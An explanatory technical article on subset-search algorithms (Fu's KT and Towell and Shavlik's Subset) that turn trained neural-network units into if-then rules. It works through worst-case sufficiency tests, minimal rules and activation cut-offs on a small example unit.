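# Subset search algorithms for turning hidden-unit weights into if-then rules

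## Reading a hidden unit as an if-then rule

Subset search algorithms translate a trained neural network into if-then rules, one neuron at a time. For each neuron, they look for sets of incoming connections that are enough to switch it on, and turn each set into a readable rule. Researchers began publishing these methods in the late 1980s, when networks were small and the main alternative, the rule-based expert system, could already show users how it had reached a conclusion. The approach depends on treating each neuron as either on or off, which is only approximately true of the neurons in these networks.

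### The unit and its equation

The literature calls an artificial neuron a unit. A unit receives numbers over its incoming connections, and each connection has a weight that multiplies whatever number passes along it. The unit adds up the weighted inputs, subtracts a number of its own called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. What comes out is the unit's activation. For a unit with n incoming connections (n is its fan-in):

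a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − θ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and θ is the bias. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The bias acts as a threshold. The activation is 0.5 when the weighted sum equals the bias, close to 1 when the sum is well above it (0.993 at 5 above) and close to 0 when the sum is well below it (0.007 at 5 below). Some papers add the bias instead of subtracting it. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* that the added term is the older threshold with its sign reversed.

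A feedforward network has its units in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Input units hold the data, output units give the answer, and the units in between are the hidden units. Training sets the weights and biases, usually by backpropagation. The program runs an example through the network and compares the output with the correct answer. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, which named subset search, showed each training example to their networks up to 500 times.

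### Why people wanted rules

Training sets a network's final weights, and they are hard to interpret, partly because there are so many. One of Towell and Shavlik's networks, which recognised promoters (short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene), had about 3,000 links. Craven and Shavlik explain in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* that hidden units also combine several inputs, so the effect of one input on the answer may depend on the values of the others. This makes it hard to tell from a single weight how an input affects the answer.

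MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on drugs for blood infections and meningitis, stored its knowledge as rules. A doctor could ask how it had reached a conclusion and see the rules it had used, or ask why it was requesting some information and see the rules that could use it. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, argued that both experts and laypeople are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions. A trained network could not explain its conclusions this way. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that without some capacity for explanation, trained networks might never reach their full potential.

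Towell and Shavlik also had a more practical complaint, that it is "all but impossible" to move what a network has learned directly into a learning system that is not a neural network. Rules are easier to use outside the network, since a biologist can compare them with a textbook and a programmer can load them into an expert system.

But MYCIN cited the rules it had actually run, whereas rules extracted from a network only describe the network, and the description can be wrong. Towell and Shavlik concede that short of copying a unit and its links exactly, there is no way to limit the kinds of differences between the rules and a reasonably complex network. The rules may miss cases that the network classifies as positive, or include cases that it does not.

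### The on/off assumption

One of the two assumptions behind Towell and Shavlik's methods is that every unit in the trained network is either maximally active, with an activation near one, or inactive, with an activation near zero. They say that most rule-extraction methods rely on this assumption, and that the exceptions are mainly methods that produce fuzzy rules (rules whose conditions can hold to a degree).

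The assumption simplifies the equation by replacing the unit's real-valued inputs and output with yes-or-no values, written as 1 and 0. An input of 1 adds its connection's weight to the sum and an input of 0 adds nothing, so the weighted sum is just the sum of the weights on the inputs that are 1. The unit outputs 1 if that sum exceeds the bias and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a hidden unit computes whether someone leaving the house should take an umbrella. It has three inputs: it is raining now (weight +10), rain is forecast for later (weight +10), and the person is going by car (weight −10). The bias is 5. Each input is either yes or no, so there are eight possible situations.

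| Raining | Forecast rain | By car | Weighted sum | Sum minus bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | −5 | 0.007 |
| no | no | yes | −10 | −15 | 0.000 |
| no | yes | no | 10 | 5 | 0.993 |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | −5 | 0.007 |
| yes | no | no | 10 | 5 | 0.993 |
| yes | no | yes | 0 | −5 | 0.007 |
| yes | yes | no | 20 | 15 | 1.000 |
| yes | yes | yes | 10 | 5 | 0.993 |

The activations in the last column are all close to zero or one, so rounding them loses almost no information. The result is a table of yes-or-no values, which can be written in a standard logical form.

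Treating every activation as 0 or 1 is more reasonable for some networks than for others. Inputs often meet this assumption already. In Towell and Shavlik's problems every input is 0 or 1, though continuous measurements such as temperature usually have to be divided into ranges first. For hidden units, Towell and Shavlik call the assumption "not particularly restrictive" because one can steepen the logistic curve. If a slope factor s multiplies the difference between sum and bias, a unit whose sum is 1 above its bias has an activation of 0.73 at s = 1 and 0.993 at s = 5. The assumption is reasonable for a network trained with the steep curve, or for one whose activations are already close to 0 or 1. It is less reasonable for a network that uses intermediate values, because steepening the curve after training changes the network's outputs, and errors from rounding those values can add up from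 layer to layer. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes such a network, which predicted the position of a robot arm from its joint angles and had real-valued hidden activations that made a unit-by-unit translation difficult. The assumption fits worst when the activation function has no upper limit. The rectified linear unit, now one of the most popular choices, outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one, so zero clearly means "off" but no single value means "on".

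### Literals, conjunctive rules and disjunctive normal form

A literal is an input stated to be on or off: "it is raining" is one, and "not going by car" is another. A conjunctive rule joins literals with "and" and draws a conclusion from them, as in "if it is raining and the person is not going by car, then take the umbrella". Each literal in the if-part is an antecedent. (Some authors, Zhang and colleagues among them, use that word for the whole if-part.)

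The umbrella unit is on in four of the eight situations. The most literal-minded translation writes one conjunctive rule for each of them, with all three inputs spelled out. A shorter list covers the same four situations:

- If it is raining and the forecast gives rain, take the umbrella.
- If it is raining and the person is not going by car, take the umbrella.
- If the forecast gives rain and the person is not going by car, take the umbrella.

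A list of conjunctive rules joined by "or" is in disjunctive normal form, or DNF. The unit is on if at least one rule applies and off otherwise. The list of four rules and the list of three are both in DNF and give the same result in every situation, but the list of three is easier to read.

Every function from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output has a DNF, because one can write a rule for each "yes" row of its table. Craven and Shavlik make the same point about whole networks. If the inputs take a limited number of values and the outputs are classes, some finite set of if-then rules describes the network exactly. The hard part is finding a readably short list of rules without first writing out the table, which has 1,048,576 rows for a unit with 20 inputs. Subset search avoids the table by working from the weights.

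### Whether a unit keeps its meaning

Towell and Shavlik's other assumption is that training does not much alter what a unit stands for. This makes sense only because of how they build their networks. Their system, KBANN, translates rules that experts have already written into a network, so nearly every unit starts out as a named term. For example, the promoter rules include terms for two regions where a protein binds to the DNA, "minus35" and "minus10", and the network has a unit for each. Training then adjusts the weights to fit real examples. If the "minus35" unit still responds to the same region afterwards, a rule extracted from it can keep the label, and a biologist will know what the rule is about.

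Towell and Shavlik examined their trained networks and found that the units' meanings were usually quite stable. They also cite Richard Sutton's 1986 suggestion that this may not be true in general, and they describe one exception, in which the original rules lack a term that the problem requires. Training then changes existing units to make up for the missing term, and the units' old labels become misleading.

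The assumption that a hidden unit has a clear meaning matters less to a rule's correctness than the assumption that the unit is either on or off. A rule that correctly states when a unit switches on remains correct whatever the unit has come to represent, but it may be hard to understand. This problem is worst in ordinary networks that start from random weights, because their hidden units never had names. A doctor may learn nothing from an accurate rule such as "if hidden unit 1 is on and hidden unit 3 is off, then the patient has the disease". Craven and Shavlik add that a meaningful feature often corresponds to a pattern across many hidden units, while each hidden unit takes part in many features. Thrun goes further, concluding that individual hidden units in such networks typically do not represent clear logical entities at all. In his view, the methods that turn each unit into rules need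 few connections per unit and on/off activations to work well, and some of their inventors had to use special training, starting weights or architectures to secure these properties.

### Reading the weights or querying the network

Subset search is one of the methods that surveys call decompositional. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes these methods as extracting rules at each hidden and output unit, then combining them into rules that lead from the network's inputs to its outputs. They need access to the weights and generally have to assume that each of these units is either on or off.

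Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it examples, record its outputs and learn rules from the record. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced one such method, Trepan, which queries the network and grows a decision tree that imitates its outputs. Because Trepan does not use the network's weights, it makes no assumption about hidden activations and can also imitate models that are not neural networks.

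Deriving rules from a hidden unit's weights is harder than learning them from sampled answers, but it can give more certainty. A rule learned from samples is supported only by those samples, whereas a rule derived from the weights can cover every possible input to the unit, including combinations that no example contains. Only a decompositional method also describes what the hidden units do, though it describes them separately, and someone has to combine the descriptions.

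Some methods fall between the two families. El Mekkaoui and colleagues label methods "eclectic" if they examine the inside of the network but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs. Craven and Shavlik prefer to sort methods by what the rules describe, with "local" rules describing single units and "global" rules describing the whole network. Zhang and colleagues instead call an explanation "local" if it covers one prediction and "global" if it covers all of them.

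### The line of work in dates

El Mekkaoui and colleagues, who reviewed 89 papers, date the first rule-extraction method to 1988, when Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano published a medical diagnosis system built on a neural network. Saito and Nakano had no names for the hidden units, so their rules linked inputs directly to outputs, but Towell and Shavlik still count the method among the subset algorithms.

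LiMin Fu narrowed the search to the individual unit. In *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991), Fu presented the KT algorithm and tried it on detecting wind shear, a sudden change in wind that endangers aircraft, from infrared sensor readings. A companion abstract, *Translating neural networks into rule-based expert systems* (1991), gives the system's full name as Knowledgetron. Fu returned to the subject in 1994.

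In between, Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version, Subset, largely as a baseline for their new method, which looks for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". They call Subset a "straw man", but acknowledge that subset algorithms were the state of the art in the published literature. In papers of 1997 and 2000, Hiroshi Tsukimoto replaced the search with an approximation whose running time grows much more slowly with the number of inputs.

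## When a set of weights is enough for a rule

A subset algorithm can write "if x₁ and x₂, then the unit is on" only if x₁ and x₂ are enough to turn the unit on regardless of its other inputs, which takes a single addition to check.

One small unit will serve as the example from here on. It has a bias of 6.5 and six inputs:

| Input | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +5 | +4 | +3 | +2 | −1 | −1 |

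Every input is 0 or 1. Some combinations clear the bias by only 0.5, so the example assumes a steep activation curve.

### The worst-case test

A set of literals fixes the inputs it mentions and leaves the others free. It is a sufficient set if the unit is on for every combination of values of the free inputs. To test a set, add the weights of the inputs it fixes at 1, then add every negative weight that belongs to a free input. The result is the lowest sum the unit can receive while the literals hold. The set is sufficient if this worst-case total exceeds the bias θ:

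(weights of inputs fixed at 1) + (negative weights of free inputs) > θ

For x₁ and x₂ the total is 5 + 4 − 1 − 1 = 7, which exceeds 6.5, so the two literals are sufficient. For x₁ and x₃ it is 5 + 3 − 1 − 1 = 6, which is too low. Adding "not x₅" removes one −1 and raises the total to 7, so x₁, x₃ and not x₅ together are sufficient.

One sum is enough to test a rule because each free input contributes separately. An input adds either its weight or nothing, so the least it can contribute is zero if its weight is positive and the weight itself if its weight is negative. The inputs vary independently, so they can all take their least favourable values at once. If the unit is on in this worst case, it is on for every other setting of the free inputs, and if it is off, the worst case is a counterexample to the rule. For x₁ and x₃, the counterexample has x₅ and x₆ on and x₂ and x₄ off.

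An expert system called MACIE, which used a neural network as its knowledge base, applied similar reasoning before Fu's work. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) describes a version in which the output unit with the highest sum wins. In one example, three output units have sums of 1, −3 and 4 while two of the three inputs are still unknown. The gap between the −3 and 4 units is 7, and the unknown inputs can change it by at most 2, so MACIE can rule out the −3 unit without more information. The gap between the 1 and 4 units is only 3, and the unknown inputs could change it by 10, so MACIE prompts the user for the input that will decide between them.

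The free inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, because a weight multiplied by such a value never contributes less than the worst case already allows for. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) rely on this in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, where they apply the test to the last layer of image-recognition networks to find a set of that layer's inputs that guarantees the predicted class. But the inputs must have known limits. Rectified linear units have no upper limit, so a free input with a negative weight could lower the sum without limit. For such networks, Hoarau and colleagues suggest estimating limits from samples, which gives a weaker, statistical guarantee.

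The rule is more sensitive to the values of the fixed inputs. Suppose x₁ is a hidden unit with an activation of 0.9, but the rule treats it as 1. The worst-case total for x₁ and x₂ then falls from 7 to 6.5, which no longer exceeds the bias.

A reverse test finds conditions that keep a unit off. It adds the weights of the inputs fixed at 1 to the positive weights of the free inputs. If this maximum total does not exceed the bias, the unit must be off. With x₁ and x₂ both off, the example unit's total is at most 3 + 2 = 5. Fu's KT algorithm learns both kinds of rules, which Fu calls confirming and disconfirming.

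### Why the sign of a weight fixes the form of its condition

The condition "not x₂" never helps to show that the example unit is on, because x₂ already contributes nothing in the worst case. The condition "x₅" does not help either, because the worst case already includes x₅'s −1. Any sufficient set that contains one of these literals remains sufficient without it. Rules therefore need only plain conditions for inputs with positive weights and negated conditions for inputs with negative weights. They never need an input with a weight of zero.

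Towell and Shavlik reach the same conclusion from the fact that activations in their networks are never negative, and they note that this conclusion makes the search considerably smaller. The example unit would have 3⁶ = 729 candidate sets if each input could appear in a rule as on, as off or not at all, but it has only 2⁶ = 64 when each input can appear only in its one useful form or not at all.

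The argument also works outside neural networks. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) applies it to naive Bayes classifiers, simple probabilistic models that also decide by comparing a sum with a threshold. In the paper's example, a classifier predicts a radio listener's age group from which of four stations the listener likes. One listener likes stations 1 and 3, dislikes stations 2 and 4, and is classified as young. Fixing the answer for station 1 raises the worst-case total by 6.43, for station 2 by 5.90 and for station 4 by 2.49. Fixing the answer for station 3 does not raise it, because liking station 3 is evidence of being old. Stations 1 and 2 together contribute 12.33, just over the 12.26 needed, so those two answers guarantee the prediction.

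### Making every weight positive

Negative weights make the test slightly awkward to apply by hand, but there is a simple way to get rid of them. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, take each negative weight w, replace its input by the opposite input, reverse the sign of the weight, and subtract w from the bias. Then they sort the weights from largest to smallest. Their example turns

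3x₁ − 5x₂ + 6x₃ ≥ 5

into

6x₃ + 5(not x₂) + 3x₁ ≥ 10

where "not x₂" equals 1 when x₂ is 0, and 0 when x₂ is 1. The two inequalities are equivalent because −5x₂ equals 5(not x₂) − 5, and moving the −5 to the other side adds 5 to the threshold. (Liu and his co-authors count a unit as on when its sum equals the threshold, hence the ≥. For the example unit this makes no difference, since its sums are whole numbers and can never equal 6.5.)

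The example unit has two weights of −1, so its bias rises by 2:

5x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₃ + 2x₄ + 1(not x₅) + 1(not x₆) > 8.5

Now no free input can lower the sum, so a set of literals is sufficient if its own weights add up to more than the new bias of 8.5. The pair x₁ and x₂ is sufficient because its weights add up to 9, but x₁ and x₃ add up to only 8. Each sum is as far from the new bias as the pair's worst-case total was from the old one.

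### Minimal sets and subsumed rules

The set x₁, x₂, x₄ is sufficient, with a total of 11, but x₁ and x₂ are sufficient without x₄. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its literals makes it insufficient. Logicians call a minimal sufficient set a prime implicant. The rule "if x₁ and x₂ and x₄, then the unit is on" is subsumed by "if x₁ and x₂, then the unit is on", because the shorter rule covers every case in which the longer one applies. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a prime implicant as an implicant (its term for a sufficient set) that no other implicant subsumes.

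In the definition, "any" means that removing any one of the literals, whichever it is, must break the guarantee. The formula for minimality in *OPTIMUS-Prime* requires this of only at least one literal, so x₁, x₂, x₄ would count as minimal because removing x₁ breaks the guarantee. The search procedure in the same paper applies the stricter meaning and keeps removing literals until no more can be removed without breaking the guarantee.

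Marques-Silva and colleagues show that, in the all-positive form, we can check whether a set is minimal by removing only the literal with the smallest weight. If the set fails without that literal, it also fails without any heavier one. For example, the weights of x₁, x₃ and x₄ total 10, and removing x₄ leaves 8, which is too low, so the set is minimal.

A minimal set is not necessarily a short one. The set x₁, x₄, not x₅, not x₆ is enough only with all four literals, although x₁ and x₂ are also enough on their own.

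### The seven rules of the example unit

The example unit is small enough to work through by hand. A minimal set needs a total above 8.5, and there are three cases.

- If the set contains both x₁ and x₂, it already has 9 and needs nothing else.
- If it contains x₁ but not x₂, it needs more than 3.5 from the remaining weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1. The minimal ways to get this are 3 + 2, 3 + 1 (with either of the 1s) and 2 + 1 + 1.
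- If it does not contain x₁, it must contain both x₂ and x₃, because the other weights add up to only 7 without x₂ and 8 without x₃. Together x₂ and x₃ give 7, and the missing amount can come from the 2 or from both 1s.

This gives seven rules. The table lists their totals under the original weights, to be compared with the bias of 6.5.

| The unit is on if | Worst-case total | Total without the lightest condition | Inputs covered | Of these, not covered by a rule above |
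|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 7 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| x₁ and x₃ and x₄ | 8 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| x₁ and x₃ and not x₅ | 7 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₃ and not x₆ | 7 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₄ and not x₅ and not x₆ | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ and x₄ | 7 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| x₂ and x₃ and not x₅ and not x₆ | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 29, which is exactly the number of the 64 possible inputs that switch the unit on.

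### Why the minimal rules reproduce the unit exactly

For any on/off unit, joining all the minimal sufficient sets with "or" produces a rule that gives the same output as the unit on every input.

If a rule on the list applies, the unit is on, because the rule's conditions are sufficient by definition. Conversely, if an input switches the unit on, the set of all n of its literals is sufficient, because it leaves no input value free and its worst-case total is the actual sum. Removing literals one at a time, as long as the set stays sufficient, eventually leaves a minimal sufficient set. The corresponding rule is therefore on the list, and it applies because every literal in the set is true of the original input.

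For example, suppose x₁, x₃, x₄ and x₅ are on and the other two inputs are off. The sum is 9. Removing "not x₂" and "x₅" leaves the worst-case total at 9. Removing "not x₆" lowers it to 8, and no other condition can then be removed, so the rule is "x₁, x₃, x₄". Removing "x₄" instead of "not x₆" gives the rule "x₁, x₃, not x₆". Both rules are in the table, and both apply to this input.

Every rule on a single unit's list is also necessary. Darwiche and Hirth point out that this is not true of prime implicants in logical formulas generally. In "(A and B) or (not A and C)", for instance, "B and C" is a prime implicant, but the formula is complete without it. For a single unit, when one minimal rule's conditions are true and every other input has its least favourable value, another minimal rule could apply only if its conditions were a subset of the first rule's, and then the first rule would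 not be minimal. Each rule therefore covers at least one combination of input values that no other rule covers, so dropping any of the seven would make the description wrong. The same holds for larger units, even when the list is inconveniently long.

### Near misses

The pair x₁ and x₃ narrowly fails the test, because the unit is on for only 15 of the 16 inputs in which both are on. If the training data don't include the remaining input, the rule "if x₁ and x₃, then the unit is on" will be right every time it applies to a training example, even though the pair is not a sufficient set.

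Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked how often this happens to rules that come from sampling. They tested the rules of Anchor, a popular tool that explains a single prediction by exploring similar examples. The models were boosted trees (collections of small decision trees whose scores add up), not neural networks. In one example, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation was that it had no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset met all four conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian. A rule that did guarantee "reptile" needed six conditions, including a tail and no legs. On two of the five datasets, Anchor's rule had a counterexample somewhere in the input space for more than 99% of the instances, and on two others for more than 80%.

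These figures count a rule as a failure if it has even one counterexample, so they do not mean that the rules were usually wrong. Some of the counterexamples may also be combinations of features that no real animal has. The worst-case test has the same weakness, because it assumes that the free inputs can vary independently, which is often false. For example, if x₅ and x₆ stand for "the patient's blood group is A" and "the patient's blood group is B", at most one of them can be on. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) deals with this by putting impossible inputs in a "don't-care set" and extending the definition of a prime implicant to functions with such a set. In the example unit, ruling out inputs where x₅ and x₆ are both on raises the worst-case total for x₁ and x₃ from 6 to 7. This makes x₁ and x₃ sufficient on their own, and the new rule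 replaces the three longer rules that contain them, reducing the list from seven rules to five.

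## How KT and Subset search for rules

The worst-case test checks one set of literals at a time, so a rule-extraction program must also choose which sets to test. The simplest approach is to test them all, but KT and Subset are more selective. They first look for groups of positively weighted inputs that could switch the unit on, then work out what values the negatively weighted inputs must have for it to stay on.

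### Trying every set in order of size

Towell and Shavlik start from a breadth-first search, which checks all sets of one size before moving to the next size. Each incoming link represents its one useful literal. The search has four steps.

1. Test every link on its own.
2. Test every pair of links, then every set of three, and so on up to the set of all the links.
3. Write each sufficient set as a rule.
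4. Delete every rule that another rule subsumes.

Their example is a unit A with four incoming links, from B, C, D and E. The links from B, C and D have equal weights, and the link from E has the same weight with a minus sign. Suppose the weights are 2, 2, 2 and −2 and the bias is 3.

No single link is enough. With B on, the sum could still be as low as 0, because E might be on as well. No pair is enough either. B and C add up to 4, but E can bring the total down to 2, and B with "not E" also gives 2. Every set of three has a worst-case total of 4, which exceeds 3, and the full set has a total of 6. The search therefore finds five rules for "A is on":

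- B and C and D
- B and C and not E
- B and D and not E
- C and D and not E
- B and C and D and not E

Each of the first four rules subsumes the last one, and deleting it leaves four.

Weights of w, w, w and −w give the same five rules and the same four survivors for any bias between w and 2w, because the worst-case total is at most w for a pair and exactly 2w for a set of three. Towell and Shavlik point out that one sentence could replace all four: A is on if at least three of B, C, D and "not E" hold. Such patterns led them to develop their M-of-N method.

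The example unit has six links and therefore 63 sets to test, not counting the empty one.

| Links in the set | Sets tested | Sufficient sets | Left after deleting subsumed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 63 | 29 | 7 |

The seven remaining rules are the minimal ones. The search cannot stop at the first rule it finds, "x₁ and x₂", because that rule covers only 16 of the 29 inputs that switch the unit on. But after finding that x₁ and x₂ are sufficient, it could skip the 15 larger sets that contain both, since each would produce a subsumed rule.

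The number of sufficient sets matches the 29 inputs because each set of helpful literals corresponds to the one input that makes those literals true and the other helpful literals false, and the unit's sum for that input is the set's worst-case total. Testing every set therefore amounts to writing out the unit's whole table, which a rule-extraction method is supposed to avoid.

### KT: positive inputs first

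Fu's KT algorithm does not treat all the links alike. Rodic (2000), in *A Hybrid Heuristic-Exhaustive Search Approach for Rule Extraction*, describes it in detail. In KT's vocabulary the unit to be explained is a "concept" and its inputs are "attributes". An attribute with a positive weight is a "pos-att" and one with a negative weight is a "neg-att". For each hidden and output unit, KT finds the rules for "on" in two steps:

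1. Find the combinations of positive inputs whose weights add up to more than the bias, ignoring the negative inputs.
2. For each of these combinations, find which negative inputs must be off so that the sum still exceeds the bias when all the other negative inputs are on. Write the rule "if these positive inputs are on and these negative inputs are off, then the unit is on".

Step 1 is a filter. Ignoring the negative inputs is the same as assuming they are all off, which is the best case for the unit. A combination that fails in this case also fails under any condition on the negative inputs. In the example unit, the weights of x₂ and x₄ add up to 6, so KT needs to consider this pair further only with another positive input.

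A combination that passes step 1 may need more conditions before it becomes a rule. The pair x₁ and x₄ passes with 7, but turning on either x₅ or x₆ would lower the sum to 6, so step 2 requires both to be off. The pair x₁ and x₃ passes with 8 and still passes with one of the two negative inputs on, but not both. Step 2 therefore produces two rules for it, one with "not x₅" and one with "not x₆".

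Rodic's worked example for step 2 contains a mistake that would produce false rules. It adds the size of a negated input's weight to the total, as if an input that is off increased the total. Zhang and colleagues' shorter account correctly adds only the chosen positive weights and the negative weights of inputs the rule doesn't mention, and counts nothing for the negated inputs.

### When KT stops adding inputs

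KT arranges the combinations of positive inputs as a tree. The root is the empty combination, and each branch adds one input. Rodic illustrates this with four positive inputs whose weights are 3.7, 3.5, 0.5 and 1.5, no negative inputs, and a bias of 3.6. The first input exceeds the bias on its own, so it becomes a rule with a single condition, and KT does not need to extend it. The second input falls short by 0.1, so KT has to extend it, and adding either the third or the fourth input is enough to exceed the bias. The third and fourth inputs together reach only 2.0, which is below the bias.

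When a unit has negative inputs, KT stops extending a combination only if its sum would exceed the bias with those inputs on as well. Passing step 1 is not enough, because the combination must also pass this worst-case test. In the example unit, x₁ and x₂ have a worst-case total of 7, so KT keeps them as a rule and doesn't try x₁, x₂, x₃. The pair x₁ and x₃ has a worst-case total of only 6, so KT sends it to step 2 but also tries x₁, x₃, x₄. That combination has a worst-case total of 8 and becomes a rule without any condition on x₅ or x₆.

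Suppose KT takes the inputs in numerical order and extends a combination only with later inputs, so that it meets each combination once. It then keeps six combinations of positive inputs:

- x₁, x₂
- x₁, x₃
- x₁, x₃, x₄
- x₁, x₄
- x₂, x₃
- x₂, x₃, x₄

Step 2 turns x₁, x₃ into two rules and each of the others into one. These are the unit's seven minimal rules, and none needs to be deleted.

In step 2, KT similarly stops adding negated inputs to a combination once the worst-case total exceeds the bias. For x₁ and x₄, adding "not x₅" gives 6, so the search continues, and adding "not x₆" gives 7, so it stops.

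KT can also abandon a combination that cannot succeed within k conditions, the maximum allowed in a rule. In Rodic's example, k is 3, the bias is 3.7 and the positive weights are 1.1, 2.0, 0.5 and 1.5. A combination of the inputs with weights 1.1 and 0.5 has a total of 1.6 and room for one more condition. Adding the heaviest remaining input brings the total to only 3.6, which is below the bias, so KT drops the combination.

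Rodic calls all three of these devices heuristics, but only the limit k can make KT miss a minimal rule. Stopping at a combination that is already sufficient skips only subsumed rules, and dropping hopeless combinations loses no rules of up to k conditions.

### Inputs that conflict

KT's stopping rules count only "non-conflicting" attributes when working out how far the remaining inputs could change the sum. This matters when inputs depend on one another. In Towell and Shavlik's promoter network, for example, each of the 57 positions in the DNA sequence has four input units, one for each nucleotide, and only one of the four can be on. If a rule already requires an A at some position, the worst case does not need to include a G there, so the rule may need fewer conditions, as in the blood-group example.

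But Rodic defines two attributes as non-conflicting if they are "not negatively correlated", and negative correlation is weaker than mutual exclusion, which the guarantee requires. Two symptoms can be negatively correlated and still occur together in a few patients. If KT leaves one of them out of the worst case because the other is present, the resulting rule can fail for those patients.

### How active is "on"?

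So far, a unit has counted as on when its sum exceeds its bias, which corresponds to an activation above 0.5. KT can demand more. In Zhang and colleagues' description, it treats a unit as true if its activation is close enough to 1 and as false if it is close to 0, and it accepts a rule only if the activation exceeds a preset cut-off β:

σ(weights of inputs fixed at 1 + negative weights of free inputs − θ) > β

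Since σ always rises as its argument rises, this is the worst-case test with a higher bar. Solving for the sum gives

(weights of inputs fixed at 1) + (negative weights of free inputs) > θ + ln(β / (1 − β))

With β = 0.5 the logarithm is zero and the original test returns. With β = 0.9 it is about 2.2, which raises the bar for the example unit from 6.5 to 8.7. None of the unit's seven rules meets this standard. The highest worst-case total among them is 8, for x₁, x₃ and x₄, and it guarantees an activation of only 0.82. Six longer rules take their place:

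- x₁ and x₂ and x₃
- x₁ and x₂ and x₄
- x₁ and x₂ and not x₅ and not x₆
- x₁ and x₃ and x₄ and not x₅
- x₁ and x₃ and x₄ and not x₆
- x₂ and x₃ and x₄ and not x₅ and not x₆

They cover 17 of the 64 possible inputs. If "off" means an activation below 0.1, another 23 inputs switch the unit off. The remaining 24 produce an activation between 0.1 and 0.9, so the unit counts as neither on nor off.

A steeper activation curve narrows this middle band. With a slope factor of 5, the extra margin shrinks from 2.2 to 0.44, so the required total is 6.94. All seven original rules pass again because their worst-case totals are at least 7. Varying the cut-off β therefore shows how much a set of rules depends on the on/off assumption. If raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the list a great deal, many of the unit's activations lie between off and on.

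### Confirming and disconfirming rules

Steps 1 and 2 find the confirming rules, which state when the unit is on. KT finds the disconfirming rules, which state when it is off, by exchanging the roles of the positive and negative inputs:

3. Find the combinations of negative inputs whose weights do not add up to more than the bias, ignoring the positive inputs.
4. For each of these combinations, find which positive inputs must be off so that the sum does not exceed the bias even when all the other positive inputs are on. Write the rule "if these negative inputs are on and these positive inputs are off, then the unit is off".

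For a unit with a positive bias, step 3 filters out nothing, because negative weights can never add up to more than a positive number. Even the empty combination passes, and KT must include it to find every rule. The example unit has these disconfirming rules:

| Negative inputs that are on | Positive inputs that are off | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| none required | x₁ and x₂ | 5 |
| none required | x₁ and x₃ | 6 |
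| none required | x₂, x₃ and x₄ | 5 |
| x₅ (or x₆) | x₁ and x₄ | 6 |
| x₅ (or x₆) | x₂ and x₃ | 6 |
| x₅ and x₆ | x₂ and x₄ | 6 |

Two of the rows stand for two rules each, so there are eight rules. Together, the eight rules cover the 35 inputs that leave the unit off.

If the list of confirming rules is complete, the disconfirming rules are redundant for prediction, since the unit is off whenever no confirming rule applies. If the list is incomplete, disconfirming rules are useful because an input that matches neither kind of rule can be left undecided, whereas with confirming rules alone it would be wrongly treated as "off". Some rules in the next layer also require a hidden unit to be off, and disconfirming rules provide the conditions for this.

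Fu treated the method more formally in *Rule generation from neural networks* (1994), which gives definitions for the interpretation algorithm and proves that it is sound. In logic, a sound procedure derives only true statements, but it is not necessarily complete, so a sound algorithm may leave some of a unit's behaviour without a rule.

### Subset: what could cancel a combination

Like KT, Towell and Shavlik's Subset deals with the positive links first. For the negative links, KT looks for inputs that must be off, whereas Subset looks for groups of inputs that would switch the unit off if they were all on.

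For each hidden and output unit, Subset carries out these steps:

1. Among the positive links, find up to βₚ subsets whose weights add up to more than the bias. Call each of them P.
2. For each P, find up to βₙ minimal subsets of the negative links whose combined size is greater than the amount by which P exceeds the bias. Call each of them N.
3. Introduce a new condition Z for this P. For each N, write the rule "if N then Z".
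4. Write the rule "if P and not Z, then the unit is on".

The user sets the caps βₚ and βₙ, which are unrelated to KT's activation cut-off β. Each P produces one final rule and at most βₙ rules for Z, so a unit can have at most βₚ × (1 + βₙ) rules.

Both searches use branch and bound. They build up a set one link at a time and drop a partial set when even its best possible completion would fail. In the example unit, one calculation can rule out every positive subset that contains neither x₁ nor x₂, because the weights on x₃ and x₄ add up to only 5.

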